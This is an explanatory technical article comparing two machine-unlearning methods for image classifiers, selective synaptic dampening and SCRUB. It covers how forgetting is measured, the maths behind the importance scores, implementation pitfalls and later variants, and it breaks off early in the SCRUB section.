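# Selective synaptic dampening and SCRUB: two ways to make an image classifier forget a class

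## What it means for a classifier to forget a class, and how forgetting is measured

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. Much of the interest in it comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask for their data to be deleted, but a trained model can retain traces of that data after the files are gone. Developers may also want to remove the influence of mislabelled, outdated or biased examples that they discover only after training.

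Class forgetting means making an image classifier stop recognising one whole class of image. Two methods from 2023 can do this without training a new network from scratch. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) introduced selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that matter far more to the unwanted data than to the training data as a whole. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) introduced SCRUB, which trains a copy of the network so that its outputs differ from the original's on the unwanted data and match them on everything else.

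### Why deleting the images changes nothing

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and passes them through layers of arithmetic. Adjustable numbers, the weights, determine what each layer computes. The last layer produces one score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These are all positive and add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

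Training sets the weights. A loss function, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label, measures how badly the network does on a labelled image. Stochastic gradient descent takes a small batch of $b$ images, works out how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little way downhill:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\frac{\partial L(x_i, y_i)}{\partial w}$$

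Here $\eta$, the learning rate, controls the size of the step. Training repeats this over the whole dataset many times.

A trained classifier consists of its weights and the fixed arithmetic that uses them. It runs without the training images, so deleting every rocket picture from the disk does not stop it recognising rockets. What the rockets contributed to the weights is also hard to subtract. Each training step started from weights that all the earlier steps had changed, so the rocket pictures also affected how every later picture of a cat or a chair changed the weights.

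Most of the evidence on SSD and SCRUB comes from a few small benchmarks. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes, cars and birds, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same image size and split, but 100 classes of 600 images each. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with its classes grouped under 20 broader labels. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, and has about 11 million weights. The Vision Transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence, as a language model does with words. The version in the SSD experiments has about 85 million weights.

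### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained model

The forget set is the group of training examples whose influence should be removed from the network. In class forgetting, it contains all the training images of one class. The retain set is the rest of the training data, on which the network should keep performing well. The retrained model is a network trained from scratch on the retain set alone. It serves as the reference for correct forgetting because it was not trained on the forget set.

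Retraining a ResNet-18 without the rocket class of CIFAR-100 took Foster and colleagues about half an hour on a desktop graphics card. One such run is manageable, but every new deletion request requires another, and the owner must keep the training data for as long as requests may arrive. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), Thudi, Jia and colleagues describe a less demanding method, which splits the data into shards, trains one network on each, and retrains only the network whose shard contained the deleted example. They add that even this may be too demanding for some owners. SSD and SCRUB are instead forms of approximate unlearning, which edits the existing weights. Neither comes with a mathematical guarantee that the data's influence has gone, so each has to be judged by measurement.

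What counts as a good measurement depends on what someone wants to remove:

- **Class forgetting** removes a whole labelled class, such as every rocket in CIFAR-100.
- **Subclass forgetting** removes one kind of object within a broader label. Rockets in CIFAR-20 carry the label "vehicles 2", which also covers tanks and tractors.
- **Partial-class forgetting** removes only some examples of a class, such as 100 training images from a CIFAR-10 class that has thousands. Kurmanji and colleagues call this selective unlearning.

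A model retrained without any examples of a class learns never to give that label. Its accuracy on the class is 0% in all of Foster and colleagues' CIFAR experiments, so 0% is the right target for unlearning a whole class. When only a subclass is removed, the retrained model can still give some of its images the correct broad label. A ResNet-18 retrained without rockets did so for 10.7% of held-out rocket images. One retrained without pictures of the sea did so for 91.5% of held-out sea images, because it had learned enough from the other landscapes under the same label. An unlearning method that reduced accuracy on the sea to zero would therefore have damaged the network's knowledge of landscapes in general. Similarly, a network retrained without 100 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images still classified about 94% of them correctly.

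### Accuracy and running time

Forget accuracy is the share of correct answers on the forgotten class, and retain accuracy is the share on the kept classes. Both terms are ambiguous, because either accuracy can be computed on training images or on held-out images that the network never trained on. In one CIFAR-100 experiment by Kurmanji and colleagues, the unaltered network classified 99.9% of the retained training images correctly but only 64.2% of the test images.

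The papers that introduced SSD and SCRUB measure accuracy on different sets of images. In the SCRUB paper, Kurmanji and colleagues compute forget and retain results on the training images, list test results separately, and report error rates (100% minus accuracy). The SSD experiments measure retain accuracy on held-out images, as Foster, Fogarty and colleagues (2024) make explicit in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning*, which reuses the same benchmarks. The SSD figures for forgotten classes also appear to come from held-out images, because the unaltered ResNet-18 got only 80.9% of rockets right, and networks of this kind usually score close to 100% on images they trained on. Comparing a retain accuracy of 75% from an SSD experiment with one of 99% from a SCRUB experiment therefore doesn't show which method preserves more.

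In *A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Image and Text Classification Models*, Safa, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2024) report each accuracy as a percentage of the original network's. A score of 100 means no change, and a method can score above 100 if its extra training improves the network.

Running time is the simplest measure, but it can also mislead. Foster and colleagues' totals include loading the model and computing the evaluation scores, which alone took roughly 110 seconds for ResNet-18. This added time makes the relative differences between fast methods look smaller than they are.

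### Two incompatible membership scales

A network can give wrong answers about a class and still carry traces of the images it trained on. Networks tend to be more confident on training examples than on new ones, and a membership inference attack uses this difference to guess from a model's outputs whether an example was in the training data. The papers that introduced the two methods both report such an attack, using a simple statistical classifier called logistic regression as the attacker, but their reported numbers mean different things.

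In the SSD experiments, the attacker learns to distinguish the network's outputs on training images from its outputs on test images. The score is the share of the forget set that the attacker then classifies as training data. Foster and colleagues want this share to match the retrained model's.

Kurmanji and colleagues train an attacker to distinguish forgotten images from images the network never saw, based on the network's loss on each. The attacker trains on the losses for some of the images and is tested on the rest, which are half forgotten and half unseen. Its score is the share it classifies correctly, so the ideal is 50%, the same as chance. The unseen images must come from the same class as the forgotten ones. Otherwise the attacker could succeed by telling classes apart, such as cats and trucks, without detecting whether the network had trained on an image.

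| | SSD's scale | SCRUB's scale |
|---|---|---|
| What the score counts | Forgotten images judged to be training data | Correct guesses on an even mix of forgotten and unseen images |
| Unaltered ResNet-18 | 93.4% (CIFAR-100, rocket) | 71.1% (CIFAR-10, one class) |
| Retrained ResNet-18 | 1.0% | 49.3% |
| Target | The retrained model's score | 50% |

A score of 2% is close to ideal for rockets on SSD's scale but would be very bad on SCRUB's, because an attacker who is wrong 98% of the time could be right 98% of the time by reversing every guess. No formula converts one score into the other, since the two attacks use different evidence.

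The target score on SSD's scale also varies with the images being forgotten. For a retrained ResNet-18, the score was 1.0% on the rocket class, 52.1% on the sea subclass and 74.2% on the 100 random images. The retrained model had seen none of these examples, yet the attack classified most of the random images as training data. The attack largely detects confidence, and a network can be confident about new images of a familiar kind. The score therefore means little unless it is compared with the retrained model's score on the same images.

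Later papers have made the scores more confusing. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) reports the share of forgotten images judged *not* to be training data, whereas SSD reports the share judged to be training data, so a good result of 0.99 in the newer paper would be about 1% in SSD's terms. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) points out that membership inference attacks detect memorised examples but miss general habits that a network picked up from the forget set and now applies to new images.

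### Is the retrained model the right yardstick?

Foster and colleagues define good unlearning as matching the retrained model's membership score, and they argue against pushing every score to zero. They borrow an example from earlier work, in which a network classifies a Boeing aircraft as a mushroom. A network that can recognise other aircraft would not make that mistake by accident, so an observer can infer that somebody has tampered with this class. Foster and colleagues call this the Streisand effect, because an attempt to hide something can draw attention to it.

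In their 2024 paper, Foster and colleagues extend the rule so that closer to the retrained model is better on every measure except running time. In the SSD experiments on CIFAR-100, the unaltered ResNet-18 had a held-out retain accuracy of 76.3%, and the one retrained without rockets had 72.8%. Taken literally, the rule would rank a method that kept all of the original accuracy below one that lost three and a half points. For retain accuracy, at least, higher seems the more sensible goal.

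Kurmanji and colleagues define successful forgetting differently for each purpose. To remove a bias, they want the highest possible error on the forget set, because the network should never again produce those labels. If wrong labels have made the network confuse two classes, they want it to stop mistaking one for the other. They want the error to be no higher than the retrained model's only when the purpose is privacy, where an unusually high error can itself expose a deleted example.

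This disagreement is narrower in class forgetting. The retrained model scores 0% on the removed class, which is also the highest possible error, so the bias goal and the privacy goal require the same forget accuracy. The required accuracies differ for subclasses and partial classes, where the retrained model still gets many images right. Even for a whole class, it still matters *which* wrong answers the network gives, as the Boeing example shows.

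Kurmanji and colleagues also cite one argument that similarity to a retrained model is not sufficient for unlearning and another that it is not necessary.

Thudi and colleagues argue that a model's weights alone cannot show that it has unlearned an image. A training step depends on its batch of images only through their average gradient, and different batches can have almost the same average. Suppose a model's owner edits the training record, replacing each batch that contained the image to be forgotten with one that lacks it but produces nearly the same step. The edited record describes a training run that never used the image and still ends at nearly the same weights. The owner could then claim to have unlearned the image without altering the model. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and show that it is possible for standard models and datasets. They conclude that only the procedure,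 open to outside audit, can support a claim of unlearning. Their argument is strongest for single images. It is harder to see how forging would work for an entire class, such as rockets, because no remaining image would carry the label and batches of other classes would have to train the network to predict it.

Comparing two networks' weights and test error can still miss other differences between them. Goel and colleagues prove that two networks can be arbitrarily close in both but differ greatly in fairness and in robustness to adversarial images, which are images altered to fool a classifier. The proof covers simple linear networks and shows that such pairs exist, but not that they are common.

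Goel and colleagues also argue that a model can forget without resembling a particular retrained one. Retraining with a different learning rate produces a different network that is equally free of the forget set, but it would score lower on a test of similarity to one particular retrained model. Their extreme example is an untrained network with random weights, which contains nothing about the forget set but has very different weights and outputs from the retrained model. Low accuracy on the retained data would reveal such a network, but variation between retrained models is a real problem, even when the training recipe is fixed. When Foster and colleagues retrained a Vision Transformer without the rocket subclass, its accuracy on rockets averaged 22.3%, with a spread of about 8 points either way, so scores of 14% and 30% could both count as matching it.

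These objections have changed practice little. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) repeats the complaint that nobody can generally audit a definition of the form "behaves as if retrained", and proposes a statistical test of independence instead. But *The Unseen Threat* (2026) still asks unlearning methods to keep their deviation from the retrained model small, for whole classes as well as for individual examples. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (2024) used the retrained model even before scoring, choosing each method's settings so that its forget accuracy came close to the retrained model's. A user with a real deletion request would not have that reference.

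## How selective synaptic dampening works and what it assumes

SSD edits a trained network once and does no further training. It scores how much each weight matters to the forget set and to the full training data, then compares the two scores to select which weights to shrink.

Selective synaptic dampening builds on earlier findings that large networks memorise some of their training examples and that weights in later layers specialise in particular features. Foster and colleagues reason that shrinking the most specialised weights removes information specific to the forget set. They argue that the general information left in the network poses little threat to privacy. In their example, detecting that a photograph contains a person is not necessarily a problem, but identifying that person would be.

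### How SSD scores a weight

The score, called importance, is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the weight:

$$F_i(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\left(\frac{\partial L(x,y)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2$$

SSD computes the same gradients that training uses, but squares and averages them instead of taking a step.

Squaring the gradients before averaging them keeps positive and negative values from canceling. Suppose one image has a gradient of +1 for some weight and another has a gradient of −1. Their average is zero, which would suggest that the weight doesn't matter, although the loss on both images depends on it. The average of their squares is 1. Gradients normally cancel like this near the end of training, because training has moved each weight to a point where the average gradient is close to zero.

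The same scores have an older use in continual learning, which means teaching a network new tasks without losing the old ones. Van de Ven (2025) reviews this use in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*. DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation scores every weight on the old task, then penalises changes to the high-scoring weights while the network learns the new task. SSD instead uses the scores to find which weights to change.

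### From deleting weights to shrinking them

Foster and colleagues build their rule in three steps. The crudest version sets a weight to zero whenever its importance to the forget set is above zero. This would make the network forget the class but also wreck the network, since most weights have some importance to any group of images.

The second version compares importance on the forget set with importance on the retain set, and deletes a weight only if

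$$F_{\text{forget}} > \alpha\,F_{\text{retain}}$$

A weight is selected if it matters more than α times as much to the forget set as to the retained images, where α is the selection threshold. Every selected weight is treated the same, whether it is barely over the threshold or thousands of times over it. A low threshold therefore deletes many weights that the other classes also use, and a high one leaves so many unchanged that the network doesn't forget.

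The final version shrinks the selected weights instead of deleting them. It also replaces the retain set's importance with importance over all the training data, $F_{\text{all}}$, which the owner can compute once and store:

$$w \leftarrow \begin{cases}\beta w & \text{if } F_{\text{forget}} > \alpha\,F_{\text{all}}\\ w & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \beta = \min\!\left(\frac{\lambda\,F_{\text{all}}}{F_{\text{forget}}},\,1\right)$$

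A smaller dampening constant λ shrinks the selected weights more. Capping β at 1 prevents a large λ from making any of them grow.

Foster and colleagues used α = 10 and λ = 1 for ResNet-18 in all their CIFAR experiments. With these settings, a weight of 0.8 that is 25 times as important to the forget set as to the whole dataset is multiplied by β = 1/25 and becomes 0.032. At a ratio of 11, β = 1/11 and the weight becomes about 0.073. A ratio of 9 is below the threshold of 10, so the weight stays at 0.8.

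The dampening therefore changes sharply at the threshold α. A selected weight has a ratio above α, so β is below λ/α and the weight loses more than 1 − λ/α of its size. With α = 10 and λ = 1, every weight that SSD selects loses over 90%, while a weight with a ratio just below 10 is unchanged. Raising α from 10 to 12 would restore the weight with a ratio of 11 from 0.073 to its original 0.8.

The other published settings are mostly harsher. For the Vision Transformer, Foster and colleagues kept λ at 1 and used α = 5 for whole classes and α = 25 for subclasses, so selected weights lose more than 80% of their size in the first case and more than 96% in the second. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where the classes resemble each other closely, they used α = 50 and λ = 0.1, and selected weights lose more than 99.8%. At these settings dampening comes close to the deletion it replaced, although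 Foster and colleagues present it as a way to treat weights according to how specialised they are. The cap on β also has no effect, since it could only matter if λ were larger than α. Setting λ equal to α would remove the jump, because a weight exactly at the threshold would then keep its full size.

The equation above, the fourth in the paper, is a better guide to implementing SSD than the paper's pseudocode, which would leave every negative weight unshrunk if followed literally. The equation takes the minimum of the factor and 1, while the pseudocode takes the minimum of the shrunken weight and the original weight. The two agree for positive weights. But for a weight of −0.8 and a factor of 0.04, the pseudocode takes the minimum of −0.032 and −0.8, which is the original weight, −0.8.

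### Why squared gradients are only a rough guide to curvature

Foster and colleagues justify the importance score by relating it to curvature. If training has reached a minimum of the loss, the slope with respect to each weight is zero, and changing one weight by a small amount δ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, or second derivative, of the loss with respect to that weight. The network therefore depends more on weights with high curvature. Shrinking a weight from $w$ to $\beta w$ changes it by $(1-\beta)w$, so the predicted increase in loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}h(1-\beta)^2w^2$. This increase depends on the size of the weight, which the importance score leaves out. The omission matters little because SSD compares two scores for the same weight, so $w^2$ would cancel from the ratio.

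Second derivatives take a lot of computation for a network with millions of weights. The usual shortcut is the Fisher information, an average of squared gradients in which the labels come from the network's own predictions. If the network gives an image a 90% chance of being a cat, the calculation uses the label "cat" with 90% weight. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the Fisher information is a well-founded approximation to curvature and becomes exact when the network fits the data perfectly.

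SSD computes a slightly different quantity, the *empirical* Fisher, which uses the correct labels from the dataset. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, show that despite its name this is not an estimate of the Fisher information. The two converge near a minimum only if the model can represent the true relation between inputs and labels and there is enough data relative to the model's capacity. Large networks tend to fail the second condition, since they can fit their training data almost perfectly. The gradient on each training image then approaches zero, and so does the empirical Fisher, but the curvature generally does not.

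Even for a single score in the last layer, the squared gradient can be much smaller than the curvature. If the network gives the correct class a probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's score is $p-1$, so its square is $(1-p)^2$, while the curvature is $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.9$, the squared gradient is 0.01 and the curvature is 0.09, which is nine times larger. At $p = 0.999$, the values are 0.000001 and 0.000999, so the curvature is about a thousand times larger.

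SSD divides one importance by another, so an error that scales both by the same factor cancels out. But the errors differ when the network fits some classes more confidently than others. Suppose it gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on the forgotten class and 0.999 on the others. The squared gradient for the correct class's score is then 100 times larger on the forgotten images, but the curvature is only about 10 times larger, so part of the apparent specialisation would come from the network's lower confidence on those images.

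A high importance score therefore shows that the training images still produce large gradients for a weight. When the score is low, those gradients have become small, but the network may still need the weight. Kunstner and colleagues accept that methods based on the empirical Fisher often work, and suggest that they do so by adapting to noise in the gradients rather than to curvature. This explanation is about training networks, so it doesn't carry over directly to SSD, but it means that good results from SSD are not evidence for the curvature argument.

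Better approximations are available. Kunstner and colleagues point out that drawing one label per image from the network's predictions gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher and takes no more compute than the empirical Fisher. Van de Ven compared several versions within elastic weight consolidation, on a task that splits CIFAR-10 into five pairs of classes. Final test accuracy was 84.9% with the exact Fisher, 84.6% with the exact Fisher computed on only 500 images, and 83.3% with the empirical Fisher. Accuracy without any protection was 69.5%, so the empirical Fisher gave most of the benefit, at least in continual learning.

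### A ceiling on the ratio, and what the code computes

Because importance is an average over images, the score for the whole training set is a weighted average of the scores for its two parts. If the dataset has $N$ images and the forget set has $N_{\text{forget}}$, then

$$F_{\text{all}} = \frac{N_{\text{forget}}}{N}F_{\text{forget}} + \frac{N_{\text{retain}}}{N}F_{\text{retain}}$$

The second term can't be negative, since it is an average of squares. Dropping it and rearranging gives a ceiling:

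$$\frac{F_{\text{forget}}}{F_{\text{all}}} \le \frac{N}{N_{\text{forget}}}$$

When the class to be forgotten is one of ten equally sized classes, the ratio is at most 10, which a weight reaches only if no other class uses it. SSD with α = 10 selects only weights with a ratio above 10, so on CIFAR-10 it should select none and leave the network unchanged.

By the same equation, the threshold that a given α sets depends on the size of the forget set. The last column below gives the ratio of forget-set to retain-set importance that a weight needs for selection at α = 10.

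| Forget set | Share of training images | Ceiling on F_forget / F_all | F_forget / F_retain needed at α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-100 class | 1% | 100 | above 11 |
| One CIFAR-20 class | 5% | 20 | above 19 |
| One CIFAR-10 class | 10% | 10 | no weight can qualify |

The ceiling did not affect Foster and colleagues' experiments, because they removed whole classes only from CIFAR-100, CIFAR-20 and the face dataset, which has 105 people. Their one CIFAR-10 experiment removed 100 random images, for which the ceiling is 500.

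They also avoided it for another reason, which is that their code does not compute the formula. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, report that the original code averages the gradients within each batch first and squares the result afterwards:

$$\tilde F_i(D) = \frac{1}{\text{number of batches}}\sum_{\text{batches } B}\left(\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\frac{\partial L(x,y)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2$$

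This brings back the cancellation that squaring was supposed to prevent, since gradients of +1 and −1 in the same batch contribute zero. The shortcut is common. Van de Ven traces it to PyTorch, a widely used programming library whose standard batch operations return only the combined gradient. Getting separate gradients with those operations means processing images one at a time.

When SSD is used to forget a class, batching lowers $F_{\text{all}}$ more than $F_{\text{forget}}$, which raises the ratio between them. Each forget-set batch contains only one class, and its images' gradients tend to point the same way. Batches from the full dataset mix all the classes, so their gradients cancel much more. Suppose every forgotten image has the same gradient for some weight and every other image has a gradient of zero. With ten classes of equal size, the per-image ratio is exactly 10. With randomly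 mixed batches of 64, the ratio is about 88, so the weight is easily selected at α = 10. The ratio could be even higher if the retained images' gradients cancelled those of the forgotten images. The ceiling of $N/N_{\text{forget}}$ does not apply to the batched version.

Lanyon and colleagues add that the batched scores depend on how the computer shuffles the images. The original SSD code can therefore give slightly different results from the same network, although Foster and colleagues describe SSD as deterministic.

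An α that suits one way of computing importance may not suit the other. In van de Ven's experiments with elastic weight consolidation, the best setting for the batched version was orders of magnitude larger than the best setting for the exact version. With each at its best setting, the batched and per-image forms of the empirical Fisher performed about equally well. Lanyon and colleagues switched SSD to per-image squaring but kept α at 10. Across 75 trained networks, held-out forget accuracy for whole classes then had a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with about 0.3 points for the original code. Stricter selection would produce this pattern, with some networks forgetting the class and others only partly forgetting it. Lanyon and colleagues say the corrected version still needs its own tuning, which they did not attempt.

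Both versions are now in use. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) squares gradients for each record separately and keeps α = 10 and λ = 1. That experiment removes one record at a time, so the ceiling equals the number of records in the dataset and is not a problem. Anyone comparing SSD results for forgetting a whole class needs to know which version produced them.

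### What has to be true for SSD to work

**Knowledge of the class must sit mostly in a small group of weights.** When Foster and colleagues removed the rocket class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, SSD changed 1.7% of the weights, or roughly 190,000 out of 11 million. This fits the assumption but is weak evidence for it, because the threshold determines how many weights SSD changes. A network might also recognise rockets through features that it shares with other classes, such as long shapes against a blue background. SSD doesn't change the weights for those features, because they matter to the retained images too. When the forgotten class closely resembles some of the retained ones, specialised weights are hard to distinguish from shared ones, and fixed settings do fail on some such classes.

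**The curvature argument assumes that the network is near a minimum of the loss.** Foster and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, but they trained their networks with early stopping, which can end training before the loss on the training images reaches its lowest point. The argument also describes small changes to the weights, whereas SSD removes over 90% of a selected weight. Curvature measured at the original weights may not predict the loss well after such a large change. In addition, a minimum for the whole dataset need not be a minimum for the forget set alone, and the gradients from the forget set's images may still point consistently in one direction.

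**SSD assumes that each weight can be judged on its own.** It measures importance using only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which has one entry per weight. The full matrix also records how each pair of weights interacts, but for 11 million weights it would have about 120 trillion entries. Ignoring these interactions can make the predicted damage too low or too high. If the network's output depends on the sum of two weights, reducing both by the same small amount does twice the damage that their separate scores predict. If the output depends on the difference between them, the same change does no damage. SSD changes many thousands of weights at once, so these errors could add up or cancel out, and SSD doesn't check which has happened.

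**The forget set must be small** so that $F_{\text{all}}$ can stand in for $F_{\text{retain}}$. Foster and colleagues say the two are nearly identical when the forget set is a tiny part of the data. The table above supports this for 1% of the data, where a threshold of 10 on one ratio amounts to 11 on the other, but not for 5% or 10%.

The substitution isn't strictly necessary. Foster and colleagues use it because they would otherwise have to recompute $F_{\text{retain}}$ for every request. With per-image squaring, however, the owner could get it by subtraction from two scores that SSD needs anyway:

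$$F_{\text{retain}} = \frac{N\,F_{\text{all}} - N_{\text{forget}}\,F_{\text{forget}}}{N - N_{\text{forget}}}$$

This works for the first request, before any weights have changed, and also removes the ceiling. The original code can't use this shortcut because its batched scores don't add up that way.

**Stored scores must stay valid as requests accumulate.** An owner who has saved $F_{\text{all}}$ can delete the training images and still process later requests, as long as each request includes the images to be forgotten. But the saved scores describe the original network, and every request changes it. Foster and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that the scores would take many requests to drift far, because each request changes only a small fraction of the weights. They add that the only harm would be to protect some weights that SSD had already shrunk, which no longer need protecting.

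The second claim seems too optimistic. A weight's gradient depends on the other weights, so shrinking some of them can make others more important to the retained classes. A stored score would then be too low, and SSD might shrink a weight that had become important. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that without a repair step, SSD can handle only a limited number of requests before accuracy on the retained data begins to fall, and that it would fall sooner with badly chosen settings.

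### Computing cost

Working out the gradients for one batch takes time roughly proportional to the number of weights, $p$. If the full training set has $b_{\text{full}}$ batches and the forget set has $b_{\text{forget}}$, the costs are:

- $O(b_{\text{full}}\cdot p)$, once, to compute and store $F_{\text{all}}$;
- $O(b_{\text{forget}}\cdot p)$ for each request, to compute $F_{\text{forget}}$ and shrink the weights;
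- $O(E\cdot b_{\text{retain}}\cdot p)$ for each request with a method that trains on the retain set for $E$ epochs, or full passes.

A CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images and the retain set has 49,500. Five epochs on the retain set therefore process 495 times as many images as a pass over the forget set. If the owner has not stored $F_{\text{all}}$, SSD must also compute it, which brings its total to about a fifth of the images processed in those five epochs.

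Storing $F_{\text{all}}$ saves less time than the formula implies, because some of the work doesn't depend on the number of images. When Foster and colleagues removed the rocket subclass, which makes up only 1% of the data, storing $F_{\text{all}}$ cut SSD's own running time by 84%. The stored scores take up as much space as the network itself, since there is one score for each weight.

The formula also assumes batched gradients. In experiments by Lanyon and colleagues, the per-image version took 373 seconds per request, while the original code took 12. The true difference may be smaller, because it is unclear whether both times include the same evaluation steps. But using the correct formula still loses much of the speed that makes SSD attractive.

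### Loss-free SSD: removing the need for labels

SSD computes importance from the loss, so it needs a correct label for every image. In *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024) remove this requirement by replacing the loss with a measure of how strongly the network's output responds to each weight. They have two situations in mind. A company might want to remove a collection of copyrighted images from a model as a precaution, without knowing whether the images were in the training data or what labels they had. Or a model might have been trained partly on labels generated by another model, and its owner may not trust those labels.

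To a first approximation, changing a weight by a small amount changes the output in proportion to the output's gradient with respect to that weight. A classifier has one output per class, and computing a separate gradient for each would be slow. The loss-free version therefore combines the outputs into one number, the sum of their squares, and averages the size of its gradient:

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\,\lVert f(x_k)\rVert^2}{\partial w_i}\right|$$

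Here $f(x_k)$ is the list of outputs for image $x_k$. The selection and dampening rules stay the same, with $\Omega$ in place of $F$. $\Omega$ comes from memory aware synapses, a continual-learning method. Benzing (2020) lists this method beside elastic weight consolidation as one of three established ways to score a weight's importance.

The same α is a stricter threshold in the loss-free version than in SSD, because the loss-free score averages the sizes of gradients instead of their squares. If a weight's gradients were all five times larger on the forget set than on the whole dataset, its ratio would be 5 in the loss-free version and 25 in SSD. With a threshold of 10, SSD would select the weight but the loss-free version would not. The ceiling of $N/N_{\text{forget}}$ also applies to the loss-free score if the code handles images separately. Lanyon and colleagues found that the original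 loss-free code has the same batching problem as SSD's.

The two versions perform about equally well overall. The loss-free version's clearest gain came with a Vision Transformer that had to forget the lamp class in CIFAR-100. Forget accuracy was 36.9% with SSD and 0% with the loss-free version, and retain accuracy was 89% with both. (The original SSD paper gives α = 5 for that SSD result and the loss-free paper gives α = 10, so one of them must be wrong.) When the same kind of network had to forget lamps as a subclass of CIFAR-20's electrical devices, the loss-free version scored 24.1% on lamps and SSD 14.6%, so the loss-free version came closer to the retrained model's 34.6%.

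The loss-free version was not always better than SSD. When a Vision Transformer had to forget the rocket class in CIFAR-100, the membership score was 10.6% with the loss-free version, 1.8% with SSD and 3.2% after retraining. Working without labels also matters less in class forgetting than in other forgetting tasks, because the label of every image in the forget set is already known.

### FiCABU: treating early and late layers differently

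SSD applies the same α and λ throughout the network, although early layers detect general features such as edges and later layers respond to more specific ones. In *FiCABU*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2025) counted the weights that SSD selected in a ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer, and found that most were in the later layers. They argue that using a single pair of settings forces a compromise between editing the later layers enough and leaving the early ones alone.

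Their remedy, balanced dampening, multiplies both α and λ by a factor $S(l)$ that depends on depth. Counting layers backwards from the output, so that $l = 1$ is the last layer and $l = L$ the first,

$$S(l) = 1 + (b_r - 1)\,\frac{\sigma(l)-\sigma(1)}{\sigma(L)-\sigma(1)}, \qquad \sigma(l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(l-c_m)}}$$

The function σ is an S-shaped curve, $c_m$ sets where it rises, and $b_r$ is the factor at the first layer. Cho and colleagues set $b_r$ to 10 and chose $c_m$ based on where ordinary SSD had changed weights. For ResNet-18, the threshold therefore rises from 10 in the last layer to 100 in the first.

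Because λ and α grow together, their ratio stays the same, and a weight in an early layer still loses over 90% of its size if SSD selects it. Such weights are much harder to select, though. For a forget set with 1% of the data, a threshold of 100 equals the upper limit on per-image scores, so the first layer would hardly change. An early weight that passes the higher threshold also shrinks less than it would under ordinary SSD, because λ is larger.

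Balanced dampening preserved only slightly more retain accuracy than ordinary SSD. When a ResNet-18 was made to forget rockets in CIFAR-20, ordinary SSD lowered its retain accuracy by 0.81 points and balanced dampening lowered it by 0.70. The average drop for classes other than rocket and mushroom shrank from 4.67 to 4.37 points for ResNet-18 and from 2.50 to 2.11 for the Vision Transformer. The Vision Transformer's average forget accuracy for those classes rose from 1.3% to 2.7%. These accuracies are probably for training images, because the unaltered ResNet-18 scored 97% on the retained data, compared with 82.5% on held-out images in the original SSD experiments. Cho and colleagues also included only classes on which ordinary SSD already reduced accuracy to that of random guessing, so the results don't show whether balanced dampening would help where SSD fails to forget.

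FiCABU's other component saves more computation and preserves more accuracy. It applies SSD one layer at a time from the output backwards, tests forget accuracy at set points, and stops once that accuracy is no better than guessing, which is 5% on CIFAR-20. Over the same group of classes, this cut arithmetic operations by 87.5% for ResNet-18 and 71% for the Vision Transformer. Stopping before the early layers left ResNet-18 with a retain accuracy of 93.1%, compared with 92.6% for balanced dampening alone, which edits those layers more cautiously, and 92.3% for ordinary SSD.

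On the face dataset, the procedure reached 0% forget accuracy with about a hundred-thousandth of SSD's operations, which suggests it stopped after changing only the last layer. If so, the earlier layers still process the forgotten person's face as before.

Cho and colleagues combined both components on a prototype chip for small devices, running a ResNet-18 with weights rounded to eight bits. Retain accuracy on CIFAR-20 was 93.1%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary SSD and 97.0% before unlearning. The chip used 6.5% of the energy that SSD used on a version of the chip without the specialised circuits.

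## How SCRUB works and what it assumes

SCRUB makes a network forget by training it further. It makes two copies of the original network and freezes one, the teacher. It trains the other, the student, for a few passes over the data until the student's outputs differ from the teacher's on the forget set but still match them on the retain set. The student then replaces the original network.

The terms "teacher" and "student" come from knowledge distillation, in which a student network, usually smaller than its teacher, learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. SCRUB's student is the same size as its teacher and starts with the same outputs, so it is already accurate on the retained classes. Training has to make it forget one class without losing accuracy on the others. Unlike in SSD, any weight can change during this process.

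### Measuring disagreement with KL divergence

SCRUB measures the difference between two sets of class probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the teacher gives class $k$ the probability $p_k$ and the student gives it $q_k$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise.

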